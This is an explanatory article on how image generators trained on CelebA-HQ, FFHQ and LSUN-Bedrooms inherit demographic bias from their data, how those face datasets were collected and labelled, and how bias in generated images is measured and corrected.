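# Inherited bias and harmful output in image generators trained on CelebA-HQ, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedrooms

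## How an image generator takes on the make-up of its training data

An image generator is a model that produces new pictures resembling the photographs it was trained on. If the training collection has many young faces and few old ones, the generated pictures usually have a similar imbalance. Researchers call this inherited bias, and much of their research on it uses three academic collections that have been used for years to train and compare generators. CelebA-HQ holds 30,000 high-resolution portraits of celebrities, selected from the larger CelebA set. FFHQ, short for Flickr-Faces-HQ, holds 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. LSUN-Bedrooms is a very large set of bedroom photographs, one category in a collection of scenes.

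Most generators trained on these sets are unconditional, meaning that they take only random numbers as input, with no text prompt or class label. When researchers count attributes such as race, gender and age group in the output, they are counting what a human annotator or a classifier perceived in each picture. These are not facts about a person, since a generated face does not belong to a real one.

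### Two ways to train a generator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs the probability that it is a real training photograph.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In one step, the discriminator receives a batch of real photographs and a batch of generated pictures, and the training procedure adjusts its internal settings so that it estimates more accurately how likely each picture is to be real. In the next step, the procedure adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its pictures as more likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.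 After training, only the generator is needed. It turns fresh random numbers into a picture in a single pass.

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this older idea could produce high-quality images, including CelebA-HQ faces and LSUN bedrooms. For each training example, they took a photograph, picked a step number at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixed in the amount of random noise set for that step. At step 1 the noise is barely visible, and at step 1,000 almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise that was added. The training loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise.

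Sampling reverses this process, starting from pure noise. It subtracts a little of the estimated noise, adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. Large-scale features of the image appear first and fine detail last.

Both kinds of model make images from vectors of numbers, and the space of possible vectors is called the latent space. In a GAN, the vector is the list of random numbers. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the noisy image plays the same role. When they blended the noised versions of two CelebA-HQ faces and denoised the blend, pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression varied smoothly between the two originals, but eyewear did not. Later diffusion models first compress each photograph into a shorter code, then add and remove noise in the code instead of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the best-known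 design of this type, which has versions trained on each of the three collections.

Regions of latent space for older faces or for darker skin form during training, without anyone defining them. The generator draws its starting points at random, so the size of a region strongly affects how often a draw lands in it. The share of older faces in the output is the chance that a draw lands in the region for older faces.

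### Why a perfect generator is a biased one

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had annotators label the perceived race of 1,000 randomly chosen FFHQ faces. The annotators labelled 4% as Black, 69% as white and 27% as neither.

Suppose that half the faces a GAN produces while training on FFHQ are Black, and that every one of those is flawless. For any type of picture, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q), where p is the type's share of the training data and q is its share of the generated images. For Black faces that gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.50), or about 7%. For all other faces it gives 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.50), or about 66%. A flawless Black face gets a low score only because the generator produces too many of them, so the next adjustment makes it produce fewer. If the generator had started at 2%, the formula would give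 67% for Black faces and 49% for the rest, and the adjustment would make it produce more Black faces. At 4%, their share of FFHQ, the discriminator outputs 50% for both groups and the adjustments no longer push the share up or down.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with the best possible discriminator, the generator's objective equals a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. If the networks have unlimited capacity, the generator therefore does best when the distribution of its images exactly matches that of the training images.

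Diffusion training also leads a model to reproduce the proportions of its training set. An image that is almost pure noise could have come from many different photographs. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all of them, each weighted by how common its kind is in the training set. A group that makes up 4% of the photographs gets about 4% of the weight at the start of sampling, and with a perfect network it makes up about the same share of the finished images. The training loss derives from a bound on how improbable the model makes the training data, and a model does worse on that measure if it assigns a group more or less than its actual share.

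A generator that produced equal shares from skewed data would thus have failed at its task, under either objective. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bias from bias shift. It defines the bias of an attribute as its share in a set of images minus its share in an ideal reference distribution. Someone has to choose that reference, such as equal shares or the make-up of a population, and it plays no part in training a GAN or a diffusion model. The bias shift is the difference between the attribute's share in the generated images and its share in the data, so it doesn't depend on the reference. A perfect generator has a bias shift of zero because its images have the same bias as its data.

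The usual score for image quality has the same blind spot. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, one passes a reference set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and keeps the internal features that it computes for each image. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each set. As *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) sets out, the score treats both sets as bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds and measures the distance between them:

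FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means the two clouds have the same centre and spread. The latent diffusion models of 2021 scored 5.11 on CelebA-HQ, 4.98 on FFHQ and 2.95 on LSUN-Bedrooms.

Whether FID registers a skew depends on the reference set, which according to Ho and colleagues is normally the training set. A generator that copies the training set's skew then scores well. Maluleke and colleagues trained three GANs on sets of faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white. The GANs' FIDs were nearly equal, at 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68 respectively, despite the very different mixes of faces. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) trains on deliberately skewed data, including versions of FFHQ and CelebA, but computes FID against the full unbiased set.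 FID then registers a skew, as long as the skew changes the Inception features.

### Where real generators depart from the ideal

The proof for GANs assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is always optimal, and real networks have neither. The textbook position has changed little since 2014. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still notes that training with real neural networks can cycle or settle at a point that is not guaranteed to be the equilibrium. A bias shift of zero therefore holds in theory for an ideal model, and whether a given generator comes close has to be measured.

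An image generator can amplify an imbalance in its training data, making its output more skewed than the data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) demonstrates this with a training set of handwritten digits that was 90% sixes and 10% nines. A small diffusion model nearly reproduced those proportions, while deeper versions of the same model tended to produce an even larger majority of sixes. Deeper models trained on CelebA, where 58.32% of the faces are labeled female, also enlarged the female majority.

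Mode dropping is more drastic, because some kinds of content in the training data never appear in the output at all. It is a well-known fault of GANs, in which a generator can get past its current discriminator with a narrow range of convincing pictures. Heusel and colleagues describe the result as a few prototypes standing in for the variety of the real data. Models trained to give every training image a reasonable probability are less prone to this. However, *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) points out that such a model may spread probability into the gaps between real examples, and so lean towards averaged faces. People tend to find averaged faces more attractive, so this error can also skew the output towards faces considered attractive.

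Image quality can also differ between groups, even when the group proportions in the output exactly match those in the training data. Maluleke and colleagues found that generated faces of a given perceived race tended to look better when that race was well represented in the training data. FID gives one number for the whole output, so it cannot show such a gap.

For proportions, these departures are often small compared with the bias that generators copy from their training data. In the GANs of Maluleke and colleagues, the Black and white shares of the training data all fell within the margin of error of the generated shares, and Zhang and colleagues likewise call the shifts they detected small. This holds for plain sampling but not with truncation, a common technique that draws latent vectors closer to their average to produce cleaner pictures.

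### The kinds of harm

Under-representation is the simplest harm. Anyone who uses a generator trained on FFHQ to make faces for an illustration or for training another system gets few Black faces, and a stronger generator will not fix this.

The same mathematics leads a generator to reproduce stereotyped combinations of attributes, because the training optimum matches the whole distribution of images, including which attributes occur together. *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found skin tone correlated with hair length in face data of this kind. A generator that learns the data well also learns that correlation. Correcting the share of each attribute separately would leave the correlation in place.

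A third harm affects people whose real photographs are edited. Many tools use a trained generator to sharpen, restyle or edit a photograph, and the generator fills in whatever the photograph leaves open with what was common in its training data. Esser and colleagues demonstrated this effect. They trained one autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, on several datasets combined, and then a second network that separates the content of a picture from the dataset it came from. They could then render the content of an FFHQ face as if it belonged to CelebA-HQ. The faces gained make-up and lost wrinkles, and as a group they became less varied in age, hair and skin. Esser and colleagues judged this by eye and give no counts, but since the model is the same throughout, the change must come from the data.

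The last harm is lower image quality for some groups. It is the hardest to attribute to the generator, because the people who judge image quality may have their own preferences.

Most of the bias an unconditional generator inherits can't be seen in a single picture. A generated face of a young white woman is not an error, since no prompt asked for something else and FFHQ contains plenty of such faces. A handful of samples isn't much more informative. If the true share of Black faces is 4%, ten random faces will include none about two times in three. Ten thousand faces should include about 400, and chance will rarely move that count by more than 40 or so, which is why Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images for every measurement. With the editing tools, however, one altered face is enough to show the harm, because it can be compared with the original photograph.

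### Warnings from the developers

The people who build these models have acknowledged the problem. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that generative models reflect the biases of their datasets, and that these are hard to remove when the images come from the internet without labels. They also warned that if generated samples spread online, the biases will grow stronger. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* also warns that neural networks often copy the biases of their training data and sometimes make them worse. It says that diffusion models cover the data better than GANs, but leaves open how far its own two-stage design misrepresents the data.

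Warnings of this sort are mostly predictions, but Yu and colleagues looked at their own model's output. They report that the faces from their CelebA-HQ model covered a broad range of perceived genders and ethnicities, but that the ages were skewed towards 20 to 40, as in the celebrity photographs. This is also an impression, unsupported by a count. By 2023 such warnings had become almost routine, and You, Kim and colleagues (2023) mention the possible bias of their CelebA-HQ faces in a single sentence of *Generative Neural Fields by Mixtures of Neural Implicit Functions*.

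Papers on tools built from existing generators give the same warning. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) presents a method for steering generators such as StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ, and notes that the method inherits any biases the generator has. *Towards Unsupervised Blind Face Restoration using Diffusion Prior* (2024) describes a portrait-restoration model trained first on FFHQ and then on part of CelebA-HQ. The paper states that the model will inherit both datasets' imbalances in gender, ethnicity and age, and may work less well for the groups they under-represent.

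## Who appears in CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, and how the faces were labelled

The mix of faces in CelebA-HQ and FFHQ is a by-product of researchers wanting many pictures of each person, sharp pictures, or pictures they were free to redistribute. They did not set a target for gender, age or race at any step.

### From celebrity photographs to CelebA-HQ

The photographs in CelebA-HQ come from CelebFaces+, a collection for face verification, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A verification system has to learn from many pictures of each person, and pictures of famous people are the easiest to find in quantity. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) uses this collection and gives its size as 202,599 internet images of 10,177 celebrities. That is about 20 pictures per person.

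The people in the collection were therefore selected first for being famous. Park and He (2026) argue in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that pictures of public figures carry over the media's conventions about who gets shown and how. They cite research on films in which the leading women were mostly in their twenties and thirties and the leading men in their thirties and forties. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), who turned the collection into CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, mention in a footnote that professional photographers took the pictures. Celebrities photographed by professionals are usually well lit and often wear makeup.

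Liu and colleagues had a "professional labeling company" mark every image for 40 yes-or-no attributes, producing more than eight million labels. The attributes include eyeglasses, "male", "young" and "attractive". Race is not included, and the closest attribute is "pale skin". Researchers who wanted to study skin tone had to label it themselves. *Fairness GAN* (2018) rated one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities on a six-step scale from ivory to very dark brown, then applied that rating to the person's other pictures.

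Karras, Aila and colleagues then made CelebA-HQ because they needed large, clean images to train a high-resolution GAN. They describe the process in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). The CelebA originals ranged from 43×55 pixels to 6732×8984, and some showed crowds. One neural network removed JPEG artefacts, and a second enlarged each picture fourfold, filling in plausible detail. The team then used the positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture, and resized it to 1024×1024. They processed all 202,599 images this way, ranked them by an automatic quality score and kept the top 30,000, about 15%.

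Images score higher if they contain detail at many scales and no direction dominates. Blurry pictures score low, as do pictures with visible halftone, the dot pattern of print. Photographs from earlier decades often survive online as scans from magazines, so they were probably less likely to be selected, but this is a guess because the paper gives no counts by age, gender or race before or after the selection. A network supplied some of the fine detail in CelebA-HQ, so a generator trained on it learns partly from another network's output.

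### From Flickr to FFHQ

Karras, Laine and Aila of NVIDIA collected FFHQ for StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, and described it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They downloaded only permissively licensed photographs from Flickr. Software located the faces, rotated them upright and cropped them. Automatic filters then removed some of the images, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo.

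The source favours people who post pictures on Flickr, and the licence rule narrows this to people who let others reuse them. Adam Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, a critical review on Exposing.ai, traced the 70,000 faces to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts, whose holders thus determined who could appear in FFHQ. The software step favours faces that are easy to detect, which are usually uncovered and turned roughly towards the camera. There are no figures for how many faces the detector missed or the filters rejected, or whose they were.

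Karras, Laine and Aila wrote that the FFHQ images, which came from Flickr, inherit "all the biases of that website" and that FFHQ has "vastly more variation" than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity and background. They gave no demographic counts to support either claim, so later researchers had to produce them.

### What the counts show

The best evidence on race in FFHQ is still the count by Maluleke and colleagues, which found that 69% of faces were white, 4% were Black and 27% were neither. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 1,000 faces in the sample as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. Sampling error alone means the true Black share could be anywhere from about 3% to 5%.

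Errors in how the workers perceived race are harder to bound. To estimate them, Maluleke and colleagues ran the same procedure on 1,000 images from FairFace, a dataset annotated for race and designed to be more balanced. The workers' answers matched the FairFace labels 76% of the time. They confused Black and white faces with each other least, so the 4% figure for Black faces is probably more reliable than the split between "white" and "neither". The 27% labelled "neither" includes everyone whom FairFace would label East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Latino or Middle Eastern, and is not broken down further.

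An indirect check gives similar results. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), a race classifier labelled about 44,000 faces from a generator trained on FFHQ as 73% white, 22% Asian (including Indian) and 5% Black. These faces are generated and the categories differ, but the percentages are close to what one would expect from a generator that reproduces the racial mix of its training data.

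The figures for gender and age come from Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*. They relied on a file of labels for FFHQ that another group, DCGM, had published, and report that 55.3% of the faces are female. The ages, again as perceived from the picture, break down as follows:

| Age band | Share of FFHQ |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 14.5% |
| 11–20 | 11% |
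| 21–30 | 29% |
| 31–40 | 22.2% |
| 41–50 | 12.6% |
| 51–60 | 7.2% |
| Over 60 | 3.4% |

Half the faces in FFHQ are of people between 21 and 40. Children aged ten and under outnumber everyone over 50, perhaps because people use Flickr for family snapshots. FFHQ has very few old people, though it does cover a wide range of ages, as its makers wrote.

CelebA-HQ is much less well documented. There seems to be no direct count of its faces by perceived race. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (2024) describes it as over 70% white and under 10% African, but takes these numbers from another paper. For the full CelebA, the makers of PULSE, a tool for sharpening blurry faces, gave a figure of about 90% white. The two figures are compatible, since "over 70%" includes 90%, but they don't show whether selecting the 30,000 images for CelebA-HQ changed the racial mix. Gender is easier to count because CelebA-HQ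 keeps CelebA's 40 labels, which anyone can tally.

### Redrawing FFHQ faces in the style of CelebA-HQ

The experiment by Esser and colleagues described in the previous section compares the two collections without using labels. FFHQ faces redrawn as CelebA-HQ faces gained make-up, lost wrinkles and became less varied in age.

Their autoencoder turns each picture into a compressed code x, and the second network, τ, converts the code and the name of the dataset into a content vector z. Training pushes z towards the same bell-shaped distribution whichever dataset the picture came from, so that z carries as little information as possible about its origin. The network is invertible, meaning that it also runs backwards. To redraw a face, one computes z with the original dataset's name and then runs the network in reverse with the other name:

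z = τ(x | FFHQ), x* = τ⁻¹(z | CelebA-HQ)

If faces differed only in how wrinkled they were, the method would match them by rank. It would turn a face more wrinkled than 90% of FFHQ into one more wrinkled than 90% of CelebA-HQ, which would be smoother if celebrities have fewer wrinkles. The method does this for every trait at once, including unlabelled ones, so the experiment usefully complements the counts, which cover only labelled traits.

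Esser and colleagues also rendered the same content in the styles of the original CelebA and of CelebA-HQ. The CelebA-HQ versions were much sharper, while the person stayed recognisable. This suggests that the selection of 30,000 images changed picture quality more than it changed the kind of face, though this is only an impression from a few examples. The autoencoder also reconstructs pictures imperfectly, so compression may remove some fine skin texture. That could explain a little of the smoothing, but not the make-up.

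### How reliable the CelebA labels are

Unconditional generators are trained without image labels, but researchers use the labels to train classifiers that count attributes in the generated images. Karras, Laine and Aila, for instance, trained 40 classifiers on CelebA-HQ, one for each attribute, and applied them to the output of generators trained on FFHQ. The classifiers therefore label those generated faces according to the judgements of CelebA's annotators.

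*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports that these annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who worked for three months. Its source is e-mails with Ziwei Liu, the CelebA paper's first author. The essay puts their pace at about 50 decisions a minute, but its own figures imply closer to four, which is still fast for judgements such as whether a face is oval. Eight million labels divided among 50 people is about 160,000 each, and three months of eight-hour days has over 40,000 minutes.

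Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested the labels in three ways, first by having two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 of the images, which is no better than random guessing.

The second test used the original labels. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures in CelebA. The two copies should have identical labels, but every attribute had contradictions, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for "pointy nose". A raw count makes rare attributes look more consistent than they are, because two annotators who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the number of contradictions by the number expected from random labelling, so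 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance.

The third test covered the 12 attributes that people can label consistently, with at least 500 images checked for each answer. The errors were uneven between the two answers. Of the faces marked bald, 43% were not, while almost all of those marked not bald were labelled correctly. Some errors come from cropping, which can remove a necklace that was visible in the full photograph. Others come from vague definitions. When Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open", the share of faces with that attribute rose from 48% to 63%. Relabelling alone would have shifted a bias figure for that attribute by 15 percentage points.

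*Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024) appears to be the newest check of the labels' accuracy. Lu and Zhong asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures, 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 CelebA images. Its answers matched the CelebA labels 79.5% of the time. Two human reviewers then examined the disagreements. They sided more often with the model on 20 attributes and more often with the CelebA labels on the other 20. LLaVA-NeXT is weak by 2026 standards, so the result is better evidence of how easily the original labels can be improved on than of what models can do.

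The results for some of the attributes that matter most here are:

| Attribute | Two annotators agree | Inconsistency across duplicates (0 = none, 1 = chance) | LLaVA-NeXT agrees with CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 99.7% | 0.02 | 97.0% |
| Male | 97.7% | 0.005 | 98.6% |
| Young | 83.1% | 0.10 | 87.1% |
| Heavy makeup | 81.9% | 0.10 | 78.2% |
| Pale skin | 76.3% | 0.31 | 22.6% |
| Attractive | 62.3% | 0.19 | 59.1% |

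The gender label is a good record of what people perceive, although it allows only two answers. The "Young" label is less reliable. In the 129 cases where LLaVA-NeXT and CelebA disagreed about it, Lu and Zhong's reviewers agreed with the model 91 times. The "Pale skin" label is too unreliable to use as a proxy for skin tone, let alone race.

### "Attractive" as a category

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, lists "attractive" among CelebA's highly subjective attributes and calls "double chin" potentially offensive. About half of the images are labelled "attractive". Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the 62% in the table is a poor result.

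The "attractive" label does follow a pattern, however. Park and He trained a model to predict it from the other 39 labels alone, and the model was right 79% of the time. This result contradicts the 2017 essay on CelebA's annotators, which concluded that the label was largely independent of the others because a map of which attributes occur together showed no clear link between "attractive" and any of them.

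They also worked out what the label goes together with. They first grouped the attributes by how often they occur together. One group combines "young" with heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings and smiling. Another combines "male" with facial hair, grey hair, baldness, a double chin and neckties. They then assigned each image to the group whose attributes it matched best and compared the results by perceived gender:

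| Best-matching group | Women labelled attractive | Men labelled attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Youth and make-up | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing, facial hair and weight | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Women are labelled attractive more often than men overall, but their rate falls far more when they look older or less conventionally feminine. Park and He say this is consistent with a double standard, in which attractiveness depends more on youth for women than for men. The size of the drop is uncertain because very few women match a group defined partly by beards and by the "male" label itself, and those who do may be unusual in other ways. The analysis also can't separate the effect of the annotators' taste from that of the choice of photographs.

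An editing tool trained on these labels to make a face "more attractive" would therefore probably make a woman look younger and more heavily made up. Those changes would reflect the preferences of 50 people in their twenties, whose individual answers no one can now check.

### Consent, children and deleted photographs

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) lists CelebA among the datasets that researchers collected without informed consent. The use of photos in FFHQ is more contentious because most of the people in them are presumably private individuals, who don't expect strangers to look at their pictures as celebrities do.

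NVIDIA states on the dataset's official page that it took care to include only photographs whose authors, as far as it knew, intended them for free use and redistribution. Harvey objects that neither the photographers nor the people pictured explicitly agreed to this use. The licences are a fair answer on the photographers' copyright, provided that users respect the conditions. Almost half of the licences rule out commercial use, and many require a credit to the photographer. However, the photographer grants the licence, and the person pictured may not know about it.

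This applies most clearly to children. Harvey reproduces age labels from a derivative dataset that put 12,581 of the faces, about 18%, under 18. More than half of those are in the youngest band, from birth to six. None of these children could have given meaningful consent, and many will now be old enough to have views about their inclusion.

Deleting a photograph from Flickr does not remove it from FFHQ, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies. Harvey checked all 67,646 source photographs twice. In 2019, 3,262 had disappeared from Flickr or become private. By August 2023 the number was 7,734, or 11%. Some owners may have just closed their accounts, so a missing photograph does not necessarily mean that its owner objected.

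To have a picture removed from FFHQ, its owner must first delete it, make it private, change its licence or tag it "no_cv", and then e-mail NVIDIA with their Flickr username. The company promises to check all of that user's photographs and update the dataset. This procedure is open to the account holder, who is often not the person in the picture. It also doesn't affect copies that others have downloaded or reposted, or generators already trained on all 70,000 faces.

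NVIDIA also asks people on its page not to use FFHQ to develop facial recognition. According to Harvey, the company added this request in March 2022, more than three years after the dataset was first described, and by then researchers had already used the faces for that purpose.

In April 2024, FFHQ's official page still offered all 70,000 images for download. It is unconfirmed whether NVIDIA has changed this since. FFHQ and CelebA both remain in use. For example, *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (August 2026), a study of how people perceive faces, trained models on both. It describes FFHQ as deliberately including broad variation in age, ethnicity and background. FFHQ's makers reported such variation, but their account of how they collected the images does not suggest that they selected for it.

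## How bias in generated images is measured

To measure a generator's bias, researchers choose an attribute and a target distribution for it, such as equal numbers of women and men. They generate thousands of images, label each one, and compare each label's share of the images with the target.

People can label the images, but a classifier is much cheaper, and most studies use one. *EquiSteer* (2026), a paper on making text-to-image models fairer, uses both. Its classifier is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images. Two annotators labelled 600 images without seeing GPT-4o's answers. After checking that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators, the researchers used it to label about 1,600 images for each test condition.

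### Bias and bias shift

In symbols, the bias of the generated images, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is:

bias = P(generated) − P(target)

Subtracting the bias of the training data gives the bias shift, and the target cancels out:

bias shift = [P(generated) − P(target)] − [P(data) − P(target)] = P(generated) − P(data)

Suppose that 55% of the training faces and 60% of the generated faces are women. Against a target of 50%, the training data have a bias of 5 percentage points and the generator has a bias of 10. Against a target of 70%, the biases are −15 and −10. The shift from the training data to the generated images is 5 points with either target.

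Zhang and colleagues drop the sign of the shift, which lets them average it over many attributes, but the sign is needed to recognise amplification. A rise of 5 points from 55% enlarges an existing majority, while the same rise from 45% produces an even split. Bias shift also depends on the classifier's threshold. Many faces are close to the boundary between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the images can move many of them across it.

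### Choosing a target

The usual target for face generators is an equal share of images for each group. This makes sense when the images will train or test another system, which needs enough examples of every group, including those that are rare in real life. With this target, researchers also don't have to decide which population the images should resemble.

The weakness of this target is that an equal share depends on how people are grouped. *EquiSteer* uses five race labels (white, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino), so each group's equal share is 20%. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) uses four, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces, so those three groups get 25% between them. For some attributes, an equal split is a useful test of a method but has little to do with fairness. For example, *Debias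 Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) aims for eyeglasses on half of all faces.

Matching the mix of people in generated images to a real population makes sense when viewers will take the images as a picture of the world. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites user studies in which generated or searched images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. Researchers mostly apply this target to prompts that name an occupation, because labour statistics provide the shares to match. In one study from the survey, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figures. An unconditional generator has no prompt, so it is unclear whether its faces should match a country, the whole world or the users of a website. Matching population shares also produces few images of a small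 minority, which doesn't help anyone who needs pictures of that group.

The third option is to use the training data's own shares as the reference, so that the measure becomes bias shift. This isolates the generator's contribution and requires no view of what is fair. But a generator that reproduces FFHQ's 4% of Black faces gets a perfect result. Smith and colleagues use "amplification" for any movement away from the data's shares, even one that reduces an imbalance. Their example also fits the narrower meaning of a worsened imbalance, because women made up 25% of the training images for "engineer" but only about 10% of the generated ones.

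Papers on correction methods often let the user decide which distribution is fair. *FairGen* (2025) treats that definition as outside its scope because it may depend on the use. d'Audiffret and colleagues take the same position about their method, and warn that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

A target is more useful with a tolerance, but most studies don't state one. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also specifies how much distance is acceptable. *INFELM* (2025) applies a threshold based on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. *INFELM* reports that most existing text-to-image models fail its version. Applied directly to the shares of two groups, the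 rule would accept any split between roughly 44/56 and 56/44.

### Fairness discrepancy

An attribute with several values has a separate difference for each one. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, combined these into one number, the fairness discrepancy or FD. If t is the list of target shares and p the list of observed shares, FD is the length of the vector between them:

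FD = ‖t − p‖ = √[(t₁ − p₁)² + (t₂ − p₂)² + …]

For a 68/32 split measured against equal shares, each share is off by 0.18, so FD is the square root of 0.18² + 0.18², or 0.255. d'Audiffret and colleagues report an FD of 0.257 on gender for an uncorrected diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, which corresponds to a split of about 68.2 to 31.8. With two values and an equal target, dividing FD by √2 gives each share's distance from 50%. FD is the same whether the generator produces 68% men or 68% women, so it can't be used to tell which group is overrepresented.

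Comparing FDs across attributes with different numbers of values can be misleading. Luan and colleagues measured an uncorrected diffusion model trained on FFHQ against equal shares. Its FD was 0.65 for their four race groups but 0.308 for the 24 combinations of age group, gender and race. The lower figure does not mean a smaller skew, since a generator that is unbalanced by race can't be balanced across all the combinations. FD fell because it squares the differences, so the same surplus counts for less when it is spread over more groups.

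Luan and colleagues also report total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is easier to interpret because it is the proportion of images that would have to change group to reach the target. For a 68/32 split, it is 0.18. Luan and colleagues found values of 0.56 for race and 0.566 for the combinations.

It is worth measuring combinations of attributes because they can be unbalanced even when each attribute looks balanced separately. If half of a generator's faces are young women and half are old men, its FD is zero for gender and zero for age, but 0.5 across the four combinations.

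FD is also weak at detecting the loss of a small group. If a group falls from 4% of the data to none of the output, the two-way FD against the data's shares is 0.057, the same as when a group falls from 50% to 46%.

Sampling adds some noise, so even a perfectly balanced two-way generator would have an average FD of about 0.056 when measured with 100 images, and about 0.006 with 10,000.

Researchers also calculate the formula's inputs differently. *FairGen* (2024), not to be confused with the 2025 paper of the same name, averages the classifier's probabilities, as do Luan and colleagues. Others count only the most likely label for each image. If a classifier assigns each of 100 faces a 70% probability of being female, the first method gives 70% women and the second gives 100%. FDs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same classifier, categories and counting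 rule.

### Correcting for classifier errors

Suppose that 4% of a generator's faces belong to some group. A classifier recognises 90% of them, and it mistakes 3% of all other faces for members of the group. It is right about 97% of the images overall. The share it counts is nevertheless

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.036 + 0.0288 = 0.0648

or about 6.5%, and 44% of the faces in that count don't belong to the group. If the generator stopped producing the group altogether, the classifier would still count 3%.

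Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, proposed a correction called CLEAM, short for classifier error-aware measurement. Let p be the true share, a the rate at which the classifier recognises members, b the rate at which it mistakes others for members, and c the share it counts. Then

c = p·a + (1 − p)·b, and therefore p = (c − b) / (a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.0648 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.04, the true share. For an attribute with more than two values, a confusion matrix replaces a and b, and a set of linear equations is solved to find the true shares.

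To test the method on generated images with known labels, Teo and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label about 9,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ. Of these labels, 64.2% were female, which gives a true fairness discrepancy (FD) of 0.201. They then ran four classifiers on samples of these faces.

| Classifier | Women / men recognised correctly | Women, as counted | FD from the count | Women, after CLEAM |
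|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 61.0% | 0.156 | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% / 97.5% | 60.7% | 0.151 | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% / 97.6% | 59.6% | 0.136 | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 53.2% | 0.045 | 63.6% |

All four classifiers misclassified women more often than men, which made the generator look fairer than it was. With VGG-16, it looked almost balanced. CLEAM brought every estimate to within a percentage point of the hand count.

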